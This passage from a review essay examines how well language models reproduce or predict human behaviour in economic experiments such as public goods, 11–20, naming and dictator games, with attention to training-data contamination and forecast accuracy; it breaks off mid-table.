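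Teo also adapted a method from Fischbacher and colleagues, asking each model how much it would give if the others gave a certain amount. For each extra token from the others, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, depending on the randomness setting. Teo puts the usual range for human conditional cooperators at 0.5 to 0.7. The model's answers were therefore much like those of a human conditional cooperator, but its contributions did not fall in the repeated game.

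Teo concludes that the model has the right reaction but does not apply it as the game goes on. The make-up of the groups is another possible explanation. If four identical agents started at 10 tokens and then each gave 5 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average from the previous round, they would give 11, then 11.6, then about 12, and level off at 12.5. Each agent would be responding to the others in every round, but contributions would rise because the group contains no free-rider. Rising contributions among copies of a model are therefore weak evidence that the model does not learn. Replacing one copy with a program that always gives nothing would be a better test.

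The evidence on the end of the game supports Teo more directly. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model almost always gave its usual amount, while people tend to give less. However, the model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it lasted exactly ten rounds. Such an open-ended game lasts only five rounds on average, so the model was probably reacting to the lack of a fixed end rather than the number of rounds ahead.

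Punishment also failed to raise contributions among the instruction-trained models. It lowered their final-round contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, whereas among people it raised them by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Some medium-sized models mainly punished the members who had given the most, even in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate for. The amount of punishment is uncertain because Teo's software counted any answer it could not read as zero.

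All of these models are small by current standards. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior in the last round shows that some larger models take account of how many rounds remain, as Teo acknowledges. But an economist who runs small models on a local computer to save money could easily get a simulated group in which cooperation never declines and punishment has no effect.

### Cooperation across 121 two-player games

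Models have done better when the task is to reproduce how often people cooperate in many different games, each played once. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, used data from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. The visitors played two-player games with random opponents and earned lottery tickets for their points. If both cooperated, each received 10 points, and if both defected, each received 5. The experimenters varied two other payoffs:

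- S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, ranged from 0 to 10.
- T, the payoff for defecting when the other player cooperates, ranged from 5 to 15.

This gave 121 games, including many versions of the prisoner's dilemma and some games in which cooperating is best for both players. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had three small open models play each game 20 times. They measured fit as the mean squared difference between each model's cooperation rate and the human rate across the games. They made the same comparison for the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

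| | Average cooperation | Mean squared difference from people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.065 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.091 | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.096 | 0.78 |

Llama's typical error is about 18 percentage points per game (the square root of 0.031), compared with 31 for the equilibrium prediction. Part of Llama's error is due to chance, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a model's cooperation rate.

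The fit took considerable preparation. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues simply asked for a choice, Llama's answers were almost random. They rewrote the instructions repeatedly, told the model to compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to reject most answers with faulty logic, although the human data include the choices of people who reasoned badly. They chose the versions of the prompt and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as large as T. People also cooperate a great deal in those games, so this selection built part of the human pattern into the method.

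A better test would use games for which no human results exist yet. Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended both payoffs to a range of 0 to 20, which added 320 games, and publicly registered their predictions before anyone ran the experiment with people. Llama's predictions differ clearly from the equilibrium in some of these games. With S = 18 and T = 14, the equilibrium has 76% of players cooperating, and with the two values swapped it has 53%. Llama cooperates often in the first case and much less in the second. This may be because a cooperator never earns less than the other player when S is at least as large as T. About 30% of the festival visitors seemed to play to avoid earning less than the other player.

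Even if people confirm these predictions, the result will apply only to games played once, so it will not show whether Llama can reproduce a decline in cooperation over ten rounds.

### When free-riding is a fault

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat free-riding as a failure to cooperate, but an agent that plays for one client may have good reason to free-ride. If the game is played once and nobody can punish, contributing nothing always earns the client the most.

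In a repeated game, the best choice depends on how strongly the others respond. Suppose that, in a group of four, the other three each give a fraction k of what the rest of the group gave on average in the round before. An extra token from the agent costs the client 0.6 tokens now. In the next round, the other three together give k tokens more, which returns 0.4k to the client. They then respond to one another's increases, and the effect shrinks over time. In a long game, the total return is

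0.4k / (1 − 2k/3)

At k = 0.9, the client gets back 0.9 tokens for a cost of 0.6, so contributing is profitable. In a ten-round game, the most profitable plan would be to contribute everything in the first seven rounds and nothing in the last three. At k = 0.6, the client gets back only 0.4 tokens, and free-riding from the start earns more. The break-even point is 0.75, slightly above Teo's range for human conditional cooperators, and free-riders in the group make contributing even less profitable. Punishment can reverse the result, as it did in Zurich. A competent agent would therefore need good data on how people respond, and people may respond differently when they think others in the group are using AI.

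The client may also have reasons to cooperate that aren't reflected in the payoffs, such as a reputation outside the game or a dislike of exploiting others. In that case, an agent that free-rides without asking serves the client badly, even if it earns the most tokens.

A company that runs all the agents in a group loses when they free-ride. In the experiment of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could earn 52 tokens per round under full cooperation and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. GPT-4o's agents averaged 48.1 and o1-mini's averaged 39.8, so the o1-mini agents would have done slightly better if none of them had contributed or punished. These figures come from groups in which every agent ran the same model, so they do not measure how much a single o1-mini agent would earn among cooperative partners.

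An agent that stands in for people should free-ride about as often as they do, and more often in later rounds if players can't punish each other. In this role, a model that always contributes can be as misleading as one that never does. An economist who tested a new punishment rule on agents that always contribute would see no improvement, because the simulated group would have no free-riding to reduce.

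## Whether a model plays the game or repeats the literature

An agent that stops cooperating in the last round may have worked out that nobody can respond afterward, or it may be repeating what many papers report, that people defect at the end. Both explanations predict the same choices in the standard game, but different ones once a researcher changes the rules. The problem affects nearly every experiment described so far, because most are famous and models have probably encountered them in training. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the training data contain the experiment used to test the model, or the experiment's results.

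### How games differ from a leaked exam

Contamination raises scores on ordinary benchmarks, where each question has a correct answer, much as a leaked exam would. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of memory. Rewording a question removes most of the advantage a model gets from having memorized it word for word. But if the model has absorbed the answer from many scattered texts, only new material will show what it can do without that help.

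A model may have read a game's rules, its textbook solution and the human results, and each can push the model's choices in a different direction. In the beauty contest, for example, the textbook solution is 0, while people's first guesses cluster near 37. A model that recalls the theory will guess too low to match typical human play, and one that recalls the experiments may match it without modeling how people reason. Teo cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18.

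Contamination can therefore lower a model's score for human likeness as well as raise it. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier exposure could only have helped their agents, so the true gap between agents and people must be at least as large as the measured one. That holds if the models had learned the human results, but a model that had mainly learned game theory might have played more like a person without that exposure.

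Whether it matters that a model repeats the literature depends on what the model is used for. Memorized results from hundreds of earlier dictator games help an economist forecast another ordinary one, but predicting how people will react to a new rule requires a model that responds to the rule.

### The dispute over the naming game

The sharpest exchange on contamination is about the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and each picks a name from a shared list. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran a version with language models, in which both players gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they did not. No agent could see the whole population, yet the population usually settled on one name, as groups of people do. The researchers presented this as a social convention emerging spontaneously.

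Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, reply that the outcome would look the same if the agents were reproducing what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the game resembled, what to do after a successful match and how the game would end. Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the game, for example by replacing names with unusual symbols, would stop models from recognizing it, since its structure remains visible. They point out that prior knowledge can contaminate people's play too, since economics students reach the textbook outcome more often than others.

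Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make three main points in their defense:

- The names all pay the same, so knowing the game does not tell an agent which name will win.
- When they asked models whether they faced one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. The best strategy the models described, to stick with the first name that works, would leave different pairs stuck on different names and prevent general agreement.
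- A small committed minority could overturn an established name. Agents following a memorized script would have kept the old one.

The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were replaying a particular published result. There may still be a weaker form of contamination, in which the agents have learned from the literature that players in such games repeat what works and adjust when it stops working. Flint Ashery and colleagues also concede that other games are more exposed to contamination. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. Such self-reports are weak evidence, so researchers have looked for games that are less familiar to models.

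### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to measure how many steps ahead people reason. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each request corresponds to a number of reasoning steps, and that number is harder to infer from choices in the beauty contest. Undercutting the other player does not reduce that player's payoff, so generosity has little effect on the choice.

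Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The table compares their requests with the Nash equilibrium, in which every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. The last row shows what each request would have earned on average against these students.

| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
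| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average earnings | 11.0 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which correspond to one to three steps of reasoning. The most common request, 17, was also the most profitable. Students who asked for 16 or less often described their choice as a guess.

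Two variants make the game more useful for testing models, because a model that has memorized only the original result would have no basis for reproducing how people's choices shift in them. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but 47% of people asked for 19, compared with 12% in the original. In the costless version, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so further steps of reasoning don't reduce the guaranteed payment. Here, 40% of people chose 19.

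### Eight models that did not match people

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on the original game, with 1,000 separate sessions for each model between February and April 2024. Every model's answers differed significantly from the students'. The more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose answers varied even more than people's. Against the Tel Aviv students, a model that asked for 19 or 20 would have earned about three shekels less than one that asked for 17.

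Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models more humanlike:

- **Instructions:** Telling the models to think step by step or to take a deep breath rarely helped. Neither did describing them as one of 143 real Americans.
- **Examples:** The models mostly copied the sample answers in the prompt, whether these were typical (18 to 20) or rare (11 to 13).
- **The original paper:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to people when they could consult Arad and Rubinstein's article, but still differed significantly from them.
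- **Further training:** After training on the students' choices and reasons, GPT-4o produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from theirs.

The last result is effectively a deliberate leak, because GPT-4o had trained on the answers it then had to reproduce. The result shows that a model can learn a human distribution, but not that it could predict a new one. Centaur, which had trained on many other psychology experiments, gave varied answers, but they still differed from people's.

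GPT-4 appeared to reason less deeply in Chinese than in English, and GPT-3.5 changed its answers when the prompt described it as a rational player or as a human. Some models misunderstood the rules. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

Arad and Rubinstein found that human choices moved significantly from 17 towards 19 in the costless version. Gao and colleagues misread this result as hardly any change, so they treat the large shifts by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet as unlike people. The models that failed to respond as people do were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did not change their answers at all.

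### Recognizing an experiment and reproducing it

To test whether memory could explain why models do better in other games, Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to write out the instructions of two games. The models reproduced the beauty contest instructions correctly in 75 to 100% of attempts, but almost never reproduced those of the 11–20 game. The same models do well in the beauty contest, so Gao and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to their success there. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two games also differ in other ways, and a model may have learned a result without being able to recite the instructions.

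Liu and colleagues tested the link more directly, with the trust game and a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe. Knobe found that people are much more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. The researchers showed two models the materials and asked them to name the source. They then compared the answers with the PAS, their score for how well a model reproduces the direction of human effects.

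| | Trust game: recognized | Trust game: PAS | Side effects: recognized | Side effects: PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.29 | 100% | 1.00 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 65% | 0.35 | 5% | 1.00 |

GPT OSS reproduced Knobe's effect almost perfectly while rarely naming the source, and both models usually recognized the trust game but did not reproduce its results. So naming an experiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like its participants. *CogGym* (2026) uses a similar check, asking models to recall the title, authors and year of the papers behind 175 experiments. Such a check can show that a model has learned about an experiment, but a wrong answer does not rule out contamination.

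Paraphrasing the materials changed scores little in tests with four models. The PAS for Knobe's experiment fell from 0.97 to 0.92, and the trust game score fell from 0.35 to 0.32. The models were evidently not relying on exact wording, but they could still have recognized the experiments because the paraphrases kept all the numbers and the structure. The trust game result is especially uninformative because the original score of 0.35 left little success for memory to explain.

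### SILICA's human benchmarks

A stronger test changes the payoffs so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with the SILICA benchmark. It covers 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) in 9,115 runs across five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with and without punishment, a set of bargaining games (ultimatum, dictator and trust), the 11–20 game and the naming game.

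Before changing the games, Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests to check how well the models match people in the standard versions. An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference because the sample is small. An equivalence test finds a match only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between model and people lies entirely within a margin set in advance. For ultimatum offers, the human average is 40% and the margin is 5 percentage points, so a model passes only if its whole interval lies between 35 and 45%. For public goods contributions, the margin is 10 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf checked whether the model's average fell within the range that human studies report.

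| | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first round | 50% of endowment | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last round | 15% of endowment | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator gift | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |

Eight models matched the average human contribution in the first round, but half the endowment is an obvious amount to contribute, and three of the eight gave the same average in every run, so those three did not match the human spread. Over ten rounds, only one model's contributions declined as people's do. Contributions from a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48% of the endowment to 7%, much like people's. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, and contributions fell furthest in the models that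 spent the most on punishment.

SILICA measures the Wasserstein distance between a model's choices in the 11–20 game and those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. Qwen3-32B came closest, at about 0.6 shekels per choice. The other ten models with a result were all further away than a program that always asks for 17, which would be about 1.3 shekels away. Two of them were exactly as far away as a program that always asks for 19. Qwen3-32B's result could reflect humanlike reasoning, but the students' choices had been public for more than a decade, so the match alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned like them or repeated published results.

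### Changes of wording and changes of content

A model that calculates its choices from the payoffs, or reliably recalls a published result, should give the same answer however the researcher lays out the prompt. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the prompt. Some changes only presented the same information differently, for example by listing the two actions in the opposite order or putting the description of the player in a table. Others added new content, such as a selfish personality, a moral label for each action or an instruction to reason step by step.

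Changes in content shifted behavior significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes in wording did so in 8 of 71. Most of the instability is therefore a response to new information, which is not necessarily a fault. But some wording effects were very large. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. Phi-3's populations agreed on a name in 90% of runs when the player was described in a sentence, but in none when the description was in a table.

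Qwen3-14B would appear cooperative to a researcher who listed "cooperate" first and uncooperative to one who listed it second, so an order effect this large can easily be mistaken for a finding about cooperation. Apparently neutral instructions can have just as large an effect. Asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Wang and colleagues found that assigning a model an occupation significantly changed its preferences, though not how consistent its choices were.

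In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) examined how far such effects undermine forecasts of a model's own behavior. They wrote many descriptions of seven economic games, keeping the payoffs the same but varying the framing and style. A player might be "Employee 47" in one version and "Player A" in another. They used some of the descriptions to fit a simple rule that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs, and tested the rule on another description. For comparison, they fitted a second rule directly to that description.

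Rules learned from one set of descriptions often predicted the model's choices less well in another, which would not happen if the model responded only to payoffs. Asking the model to reason before answering helped on average, but not in every case. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better than the others. Results from one version of a game may therefore not predict a model's choices in another version, even if the payoffs are identical.

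Zelmer found that people contribute more when the instructions frame the choice positively, so an agent that ignored wording entirely would not be humanlike either. An agent that stands in for people should react to such a frame about as much as they do, while an agent that invests a client's money should probably ignore it.

### When refusing an offer pays 40

SILICA tests for memorization with four versions of each game. The first is the standard game, the second has a new cover story and labels, and the third also has different numbers. In the fourth, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that they no longer reward the behavior known from the literature. For example, cooperation becomes the best choice in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, and in the 11–20 game, the bonus goes to the higher request instead of the lower one.

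In an altered version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. A responder offered 37 should refuse, since refusing earns 3 points more. But a model that has learned that people reject offers below about a third would accept. Only offers between about 30 and 40 distinguish a model that plays the game from one that repeats the literature, because both would refuse lower offers and accept higher ones.

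In the original design, the same model made the offers and responded to them. Seven of nine models never made an offer in the critical range, so there was no data on how they would respond to one. Bin Tareaf therefore set the offers in advance. Each model responded to nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, both with and without the payment for refusing. Two of the offers, 33 and 37, were in the critical range.

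The table shows how the highest offer a model usually rejected changed when refusing began to pay 40. Based on the payoffs, that offer should be 37.

| Effect of the payment | Models |
|---|---|
| Boundary at 37 | R1-Distill |
| Boundary moved up | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Boundary appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Boundary moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral (50 to 45) |
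| Boundary did not move | The three remaining models |
| No clear boundary | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |

R1-Distill, the only model in the test trained specifically to reason, rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B is the best example of a model that appears to answer from memory. It had no cutoff between rejecting and accepting offers in the standard game. It had one only when the payoffs changed, and that cutoff was close to the human one. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have.

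Bin Tareaf counts R1-Distill as the only model that responded correctly, but Qwen2.5-7B may deserve more credit. Its boundary of 40 means that it also rejected an offer worth exactly as much as refusing. If it consistently rejected the lower offers, this boundary did not reduce its payoff.

Many of the other models followed neither the payoffs nor the human results, which is a bigger problem than contamination. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more. An average rejection rate would hide this failure, because a model that rejects everything in the altered game appears to be responding to the new incentive.

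The altered version can distinguish calculation from memory, but it can't show whether a model plays like a human because it has no human baseline. People offered 45 might still reject it as unfair, even though refusing pays only 40. A client would want a negotiating agent to behave as R1-Distill does, but an economist simulating a human responder would first need to run the altered game with people.

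### Memory in the other games

In the altered prisoner's dilemma, some models also showed signs of repeating memorized play from the standard game. Defecting no longer gave an advantage in any round, yet Qwen3-32B defected in 32% of last rounds and never in earlier ones. People often defect at the end of the standard game, where they have an incentive to. Three of the ten models with usable data showed this last-round effect in the altered game.

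The naming game at first seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg even more strongly. Six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point the benchmark could detect. In the five for which Bin Tareaf had kept full records, both players in each of the first 20 pairs chose the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the models were retrieving a convention instead of negotiating one.

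However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, these five models still settled on the same name as before, but needed 75 to 129 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B took 14 to 24 times as long as before and reached agreement in only two of three runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues are therefore right that interaction matters, although much of the agreement came from a shared preference for a particular name, acquired in training.

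The models also responded to committed minorities differently than people did. In human groups, a minority of 21 to 25% can overturn a convention. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate this threshold, two had a threshold of 20% and five had one of at least 30%.

SILICA's results apply to a narrow range of models. All 12 were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and seven belong to the Qwen family. Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so they may do better in ordinary use. The evidence on reasoning comes from R1-Distill alone, which completed only part of the program. In the bargaining and 11–20 games, Bin Tareaf tested each change of wording or content only twice per model, too few runs for a statistical test. He worked alone, without an independent analyst, but published the full records and deposited the analysis plan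 about three hours before the first run.

### What the remedies leave open

Altered payoffs are probably the best inexpensive check, because the researcher knows in advance where the remembered answer differs from the one the incentives favor. They work less well for models that calculate accurately. Such a model may refuse 37 because it compared two numbers, which reveals little about whether it has learned how people behave. Running the altered game with human participants would test that directly, but the researcher would have to recruit them.

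A completely new game has no published solution or results for a model to repeat. But every new game resembles some old one, and a model may apply what it has read about the old one. People also draw on similar situations, so this is not always a flaw. Some researchers now build agents and validate them on newly generated games. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) combines a new variant of the 11–20 game with opponents that reason a fixed number of steps. The correct request depends on the opponent, so knowing that people usually ask for 17 does not help. The prompt either describes how the opponent reasons or shows only the opponent's past choices, from which the model has to infer the reasoning. This design tests reasoning about others well, but it too needs human participants before it can test whether a model behaves like people.

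A model cannot have memorized human choices that nobody has released. But in a familiar game, new data will usually resemble the old. A model trained on reports of earlier dictator games can predict roughly what the next group of students will give, so unpublished data from a standard experiment rule out only memorization of that particular sample. Unpublished data are more informative when the experiment changes something that earlier studies kept fixed. They stop protecting against memorization once the researcher publishes them, as happened with the MobLab records.

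Studies published after a model's training data end are easier to find, but the publication date can be misleading. Gao and colleagues circulated four versions of their article between August 2024 and January 2025, before PNAS published it, so a model trained in early 2025 could have learned the results from a draft. A new study on a familiar topic may also confirm what many earlier papers reported. The test constantly needs new studies, because an experiment that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen to their own findings on the 11–20 game.

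Barrie and Törnberg think the problem cannot be solved in simulations of this kind unless researchers strictly control the training data. Researchers with that control could train two otherwise similar models, one with the literature on experimental games and one without it, and measure how much the literature changes the models' choices. Only the developers could run this comparison for the commercial models that most researchers use.

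## Predicting human choices in dictator games and in new games

Knowledge of past experiments helps in forecasting. An economist who wants to know how people will divide $100 can use any model that predicts this accurately, even if the model itself would divide the money very differently. As a dictator in the MobLab tests, GPT-4 gave away half. But when other researchers asked it how 1,000 people would choose in similar games, it predicted that more than a fifth would give nothing.

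A model can also make the same mistake when playing a game and when predicting how people will play it. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT cooperated more than people did and overestimated how much people would cooperate. An agent's owner may be happy for it to cooperate generously, but would still want it to predict accurately how often strangers won't cooperate.

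### What counts as a good forecast

Huang and colleagues scored the MobLab forecasts by the error per person and by the error in the distribution of choices. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Researchers who study groups also use the error in the average and check whether a forecaster ranks several versions of an experiment correctly.

In the invented example below, people play three versions of a dictator game with $100, and three forecasters predict the average gift in each.

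| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $20 | $25 | $30 | – | – |
| Forecaster A | $32 | $37 | $42 | $12.00 | Correct |
| Forecaster B | $25 | $25 | $25 | $3.33 | None |
| Forecaster C | $15 | $25 | $35 | $3.33 | Correct |

Forecaster A is $12 too high every time, but this error cancels out when a researcher subtracts its forecast for one version from its forecast for another, so its treatment effects are exactly right. Forecaster B has a small error but is useless for choosing between versions. Forecaster C ranks the versions correctly but doubles every difference between them. A charity setting a budget would do better with B or C than with A, while a charity that only has to pick the most effective version could use A or C.

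Researchers often use a correlation to summarise how well predictions match actual results. Both A and C have a correlation of 1 with the human averages, because a correlation is unaffected by adding the same error to every prediction or exaggerating every difference by the same factor. Researchers therefore also need to report separate figures for the level of the predictions and the size of the effects.

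Errors in predicting individuals are usually the hardest to reduce. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which "digital twins", agents modeled on particular people, did not yet replicate those people's views. On MobLab, even the best model's prediction of a person's choice in a new game was off by about 25 points out of 100.

### Dictator games from 12 countries

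The dictator game is a good starting point for group forecasts because a dictator's choice depends on how much they care about the other person, not on what they expect that person to do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) built a public benchmark to test how well large language models predict the way people balance their own interests against another person's. It contains 106 sets of instructions from dictator games in 12 countries, together with the original participants' choices.

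Capraro and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, and none met the benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified the three main groups: people who keep everything, split equally or give everything away. But both underestimated selfishness and overestimated altruism, which they call an optimistic bias.

An earlier version of the work, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), describes the method and the errors in detail. It used 108 sets of instructions from 38 articles and did not yet include GPT-4o. It included unpublished articles because journals may prefer striking results. Capraro and colleagues gave each chatbot the instructions participants had read, asked it to imagine 1,000 people in the relevant country, and had it estimate how many would make each choice.

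In one experiment, people found ten $1 bills in an envelope and took as many as they liked. GPT-4 estimated that 200 people would take all ten, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave everything. If each group divides evenly among the amounts it covers, the average amount left is $3.75.

The table compares GPT-4's forecasts with human choices in the standard game. The averages cover 94 experiments, and the other rows cover the 41 for which the full distribution was available.

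| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4's forecast was too high in 74 of the 94 experiments. A forecaster who ignored the instructions and always predicted 28.3%, the average from Engel's meta-analysis, would have missed the overall average by about 2 percentage points, compared with GPT-4's 12.

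Most of the error comes from GPT-4 predicting that too many people give everything away. A person who gives everything adds as much to the average as two people who give half. This group contributes 21.6 points to the average gift in GPT-4's forecasts and 8.5 points in the human data. The difference of about 13 points is slightly larger than the whole gap between the two averages. GPT-4 also predicted too few equal splits, which offsets part of this difference.

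Subtracting 12 points from every forecast would not correct for this, because the error changes with the rules. In eight of the experiments, the dictator could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give and that equal splits would become rare, but it forecast an average gift of 17.6%, when people on average took 16.7%. Subtracting 12 points would still have left a forecast gift of 5.6%.

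Six other versions let the dictator give either everything or nothing and differed only in the verb that described the choice. When the instructions used "boost", 5% of people gave the money away, compared with 29% when the instructions used "steal". GPT-4 predicted 36.8% and 55%, both far too high. It correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, and its predicted difference of 18 points was fairly close to the actual 24. But it did not predict that "boost" would produce less altruism than "donate", "demand" or "take".

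Memory of particular papers does not seem to have helped GPT-4 much, since its errors did not vary significantly with an article's citation count or with whether the article appeared before 2021, when the training data ended. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism could come from the training text or from later training on human feedback, but they did not test either explanation. Bard and Bing often misunderstood the question or repeated the same mistakes.

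Newer models may be less optimistic about people's generosity. When Huang and colleagues asked leading models of 2026 to predict the full distribution of first moves on MobLab, the answers were within 5 to 9 points of the human data. These figures are averages over several games, so we can't tell from them whether the models still overestimate how many people give everything away.

### Acting as a person and predicting that person

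In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) had models act as a persona in one set of dictator games and predict what people would do in another. Each of the ten models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, was given 10,000 games. Every game came with a randomly generated persona that had an age, income, occupation and personality type. Ma also varied the amount of money, whether the dictator could take as well as give, and whether the other player was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the dictator would meet afterward.

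When the models acted as the persona, they mostly gave nothing or half. People also give these amounts most often, but their other gifts are spread more evenly across the range. Ma checked whether each feature of the persona or the game changed the gift in the direction that human studies report. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters matched the human direction on ten features, both when acting and when predicting. GPT-4o matched it on two when acting and four when predicting. Ma reports these scores out of 14, but the highest possible score is 12 because human research shows no clear direction for two of the features.

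The models responded more reliably to the situation than to the persona. Eight of the ten gave more when the dictator would meet the other player, but none reproduced the effect of age.

These counts are a rough measure. They record whether an effect is statistically significant and in the right direction, but not whether it is the right size. Nobody had played Ma's exact games with real people. The counts also depend on how well each model did arithmetic, because Ma kept only the games in which the model had calculated the payoffs correctly. That left 9,561 games for GPT-4o but only 535 for the smallest Qwen model. With so few games, real effects can easily fail to reach significance. Of the two models with the fewest usable games, one agreed with people on one feature and the other on none.

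Asking for a prediction instead of a choice helped GPT-4o a little in Ma's experiment, while a similar change helped most models a great deal on MobLab. This is probably because the MobLab researchers asked for percentages, while Ma asked for a single amount each time. To reflect the variety of human choices, a model in Ma's experiment had to vary its own answers, which models generally do badly.

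### Building agents for games that nobody has played

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, address this lack of variety by giving different agents different instructions. It is hard to find instructions that still work when the game changes. In their example, an agent told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 may match human gifts perfectly in a $20 dictator game, but it cannot follow that instruction when the sum is $5. Comparing the agent with other people who played the $20 game would not reveal the problem. The instruction "You are self-interested but fair" can apply to both sums, and even to a public goods game.

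In this method, the researcher writes candidate instructions based on a theory of how people decide, finds the mixture of instructions that best fits human choices in one game, and then checks that mixture against human choices in a different but related game. A mixture must pass this check before the researcher uses it to predict choices in a game that has no human data.

Manning and Horton started with the 11–20 money request game and used GPT-4o throughout. Without special instructions, the model asked for 19 shekels in 87% of its answers. They then wrote ten instructions, most of which described how many steps ahead an agent thinks, and weighted the resulting agents to fit the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. Agents that vary between one and three steps received 47% of the weight, and those that vary between zero and five received 34%. Most of the remaining weight went to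 agents that pick low numbers at random or take the largest guaranteed payment.

They measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when people make choices the forecast treats as very unlikely. The table shows the divergence from human choices in the original game and in the two variants they had set aside for the check.

| | Original game | Costless version | Cycle version |
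|---|---|---|---|
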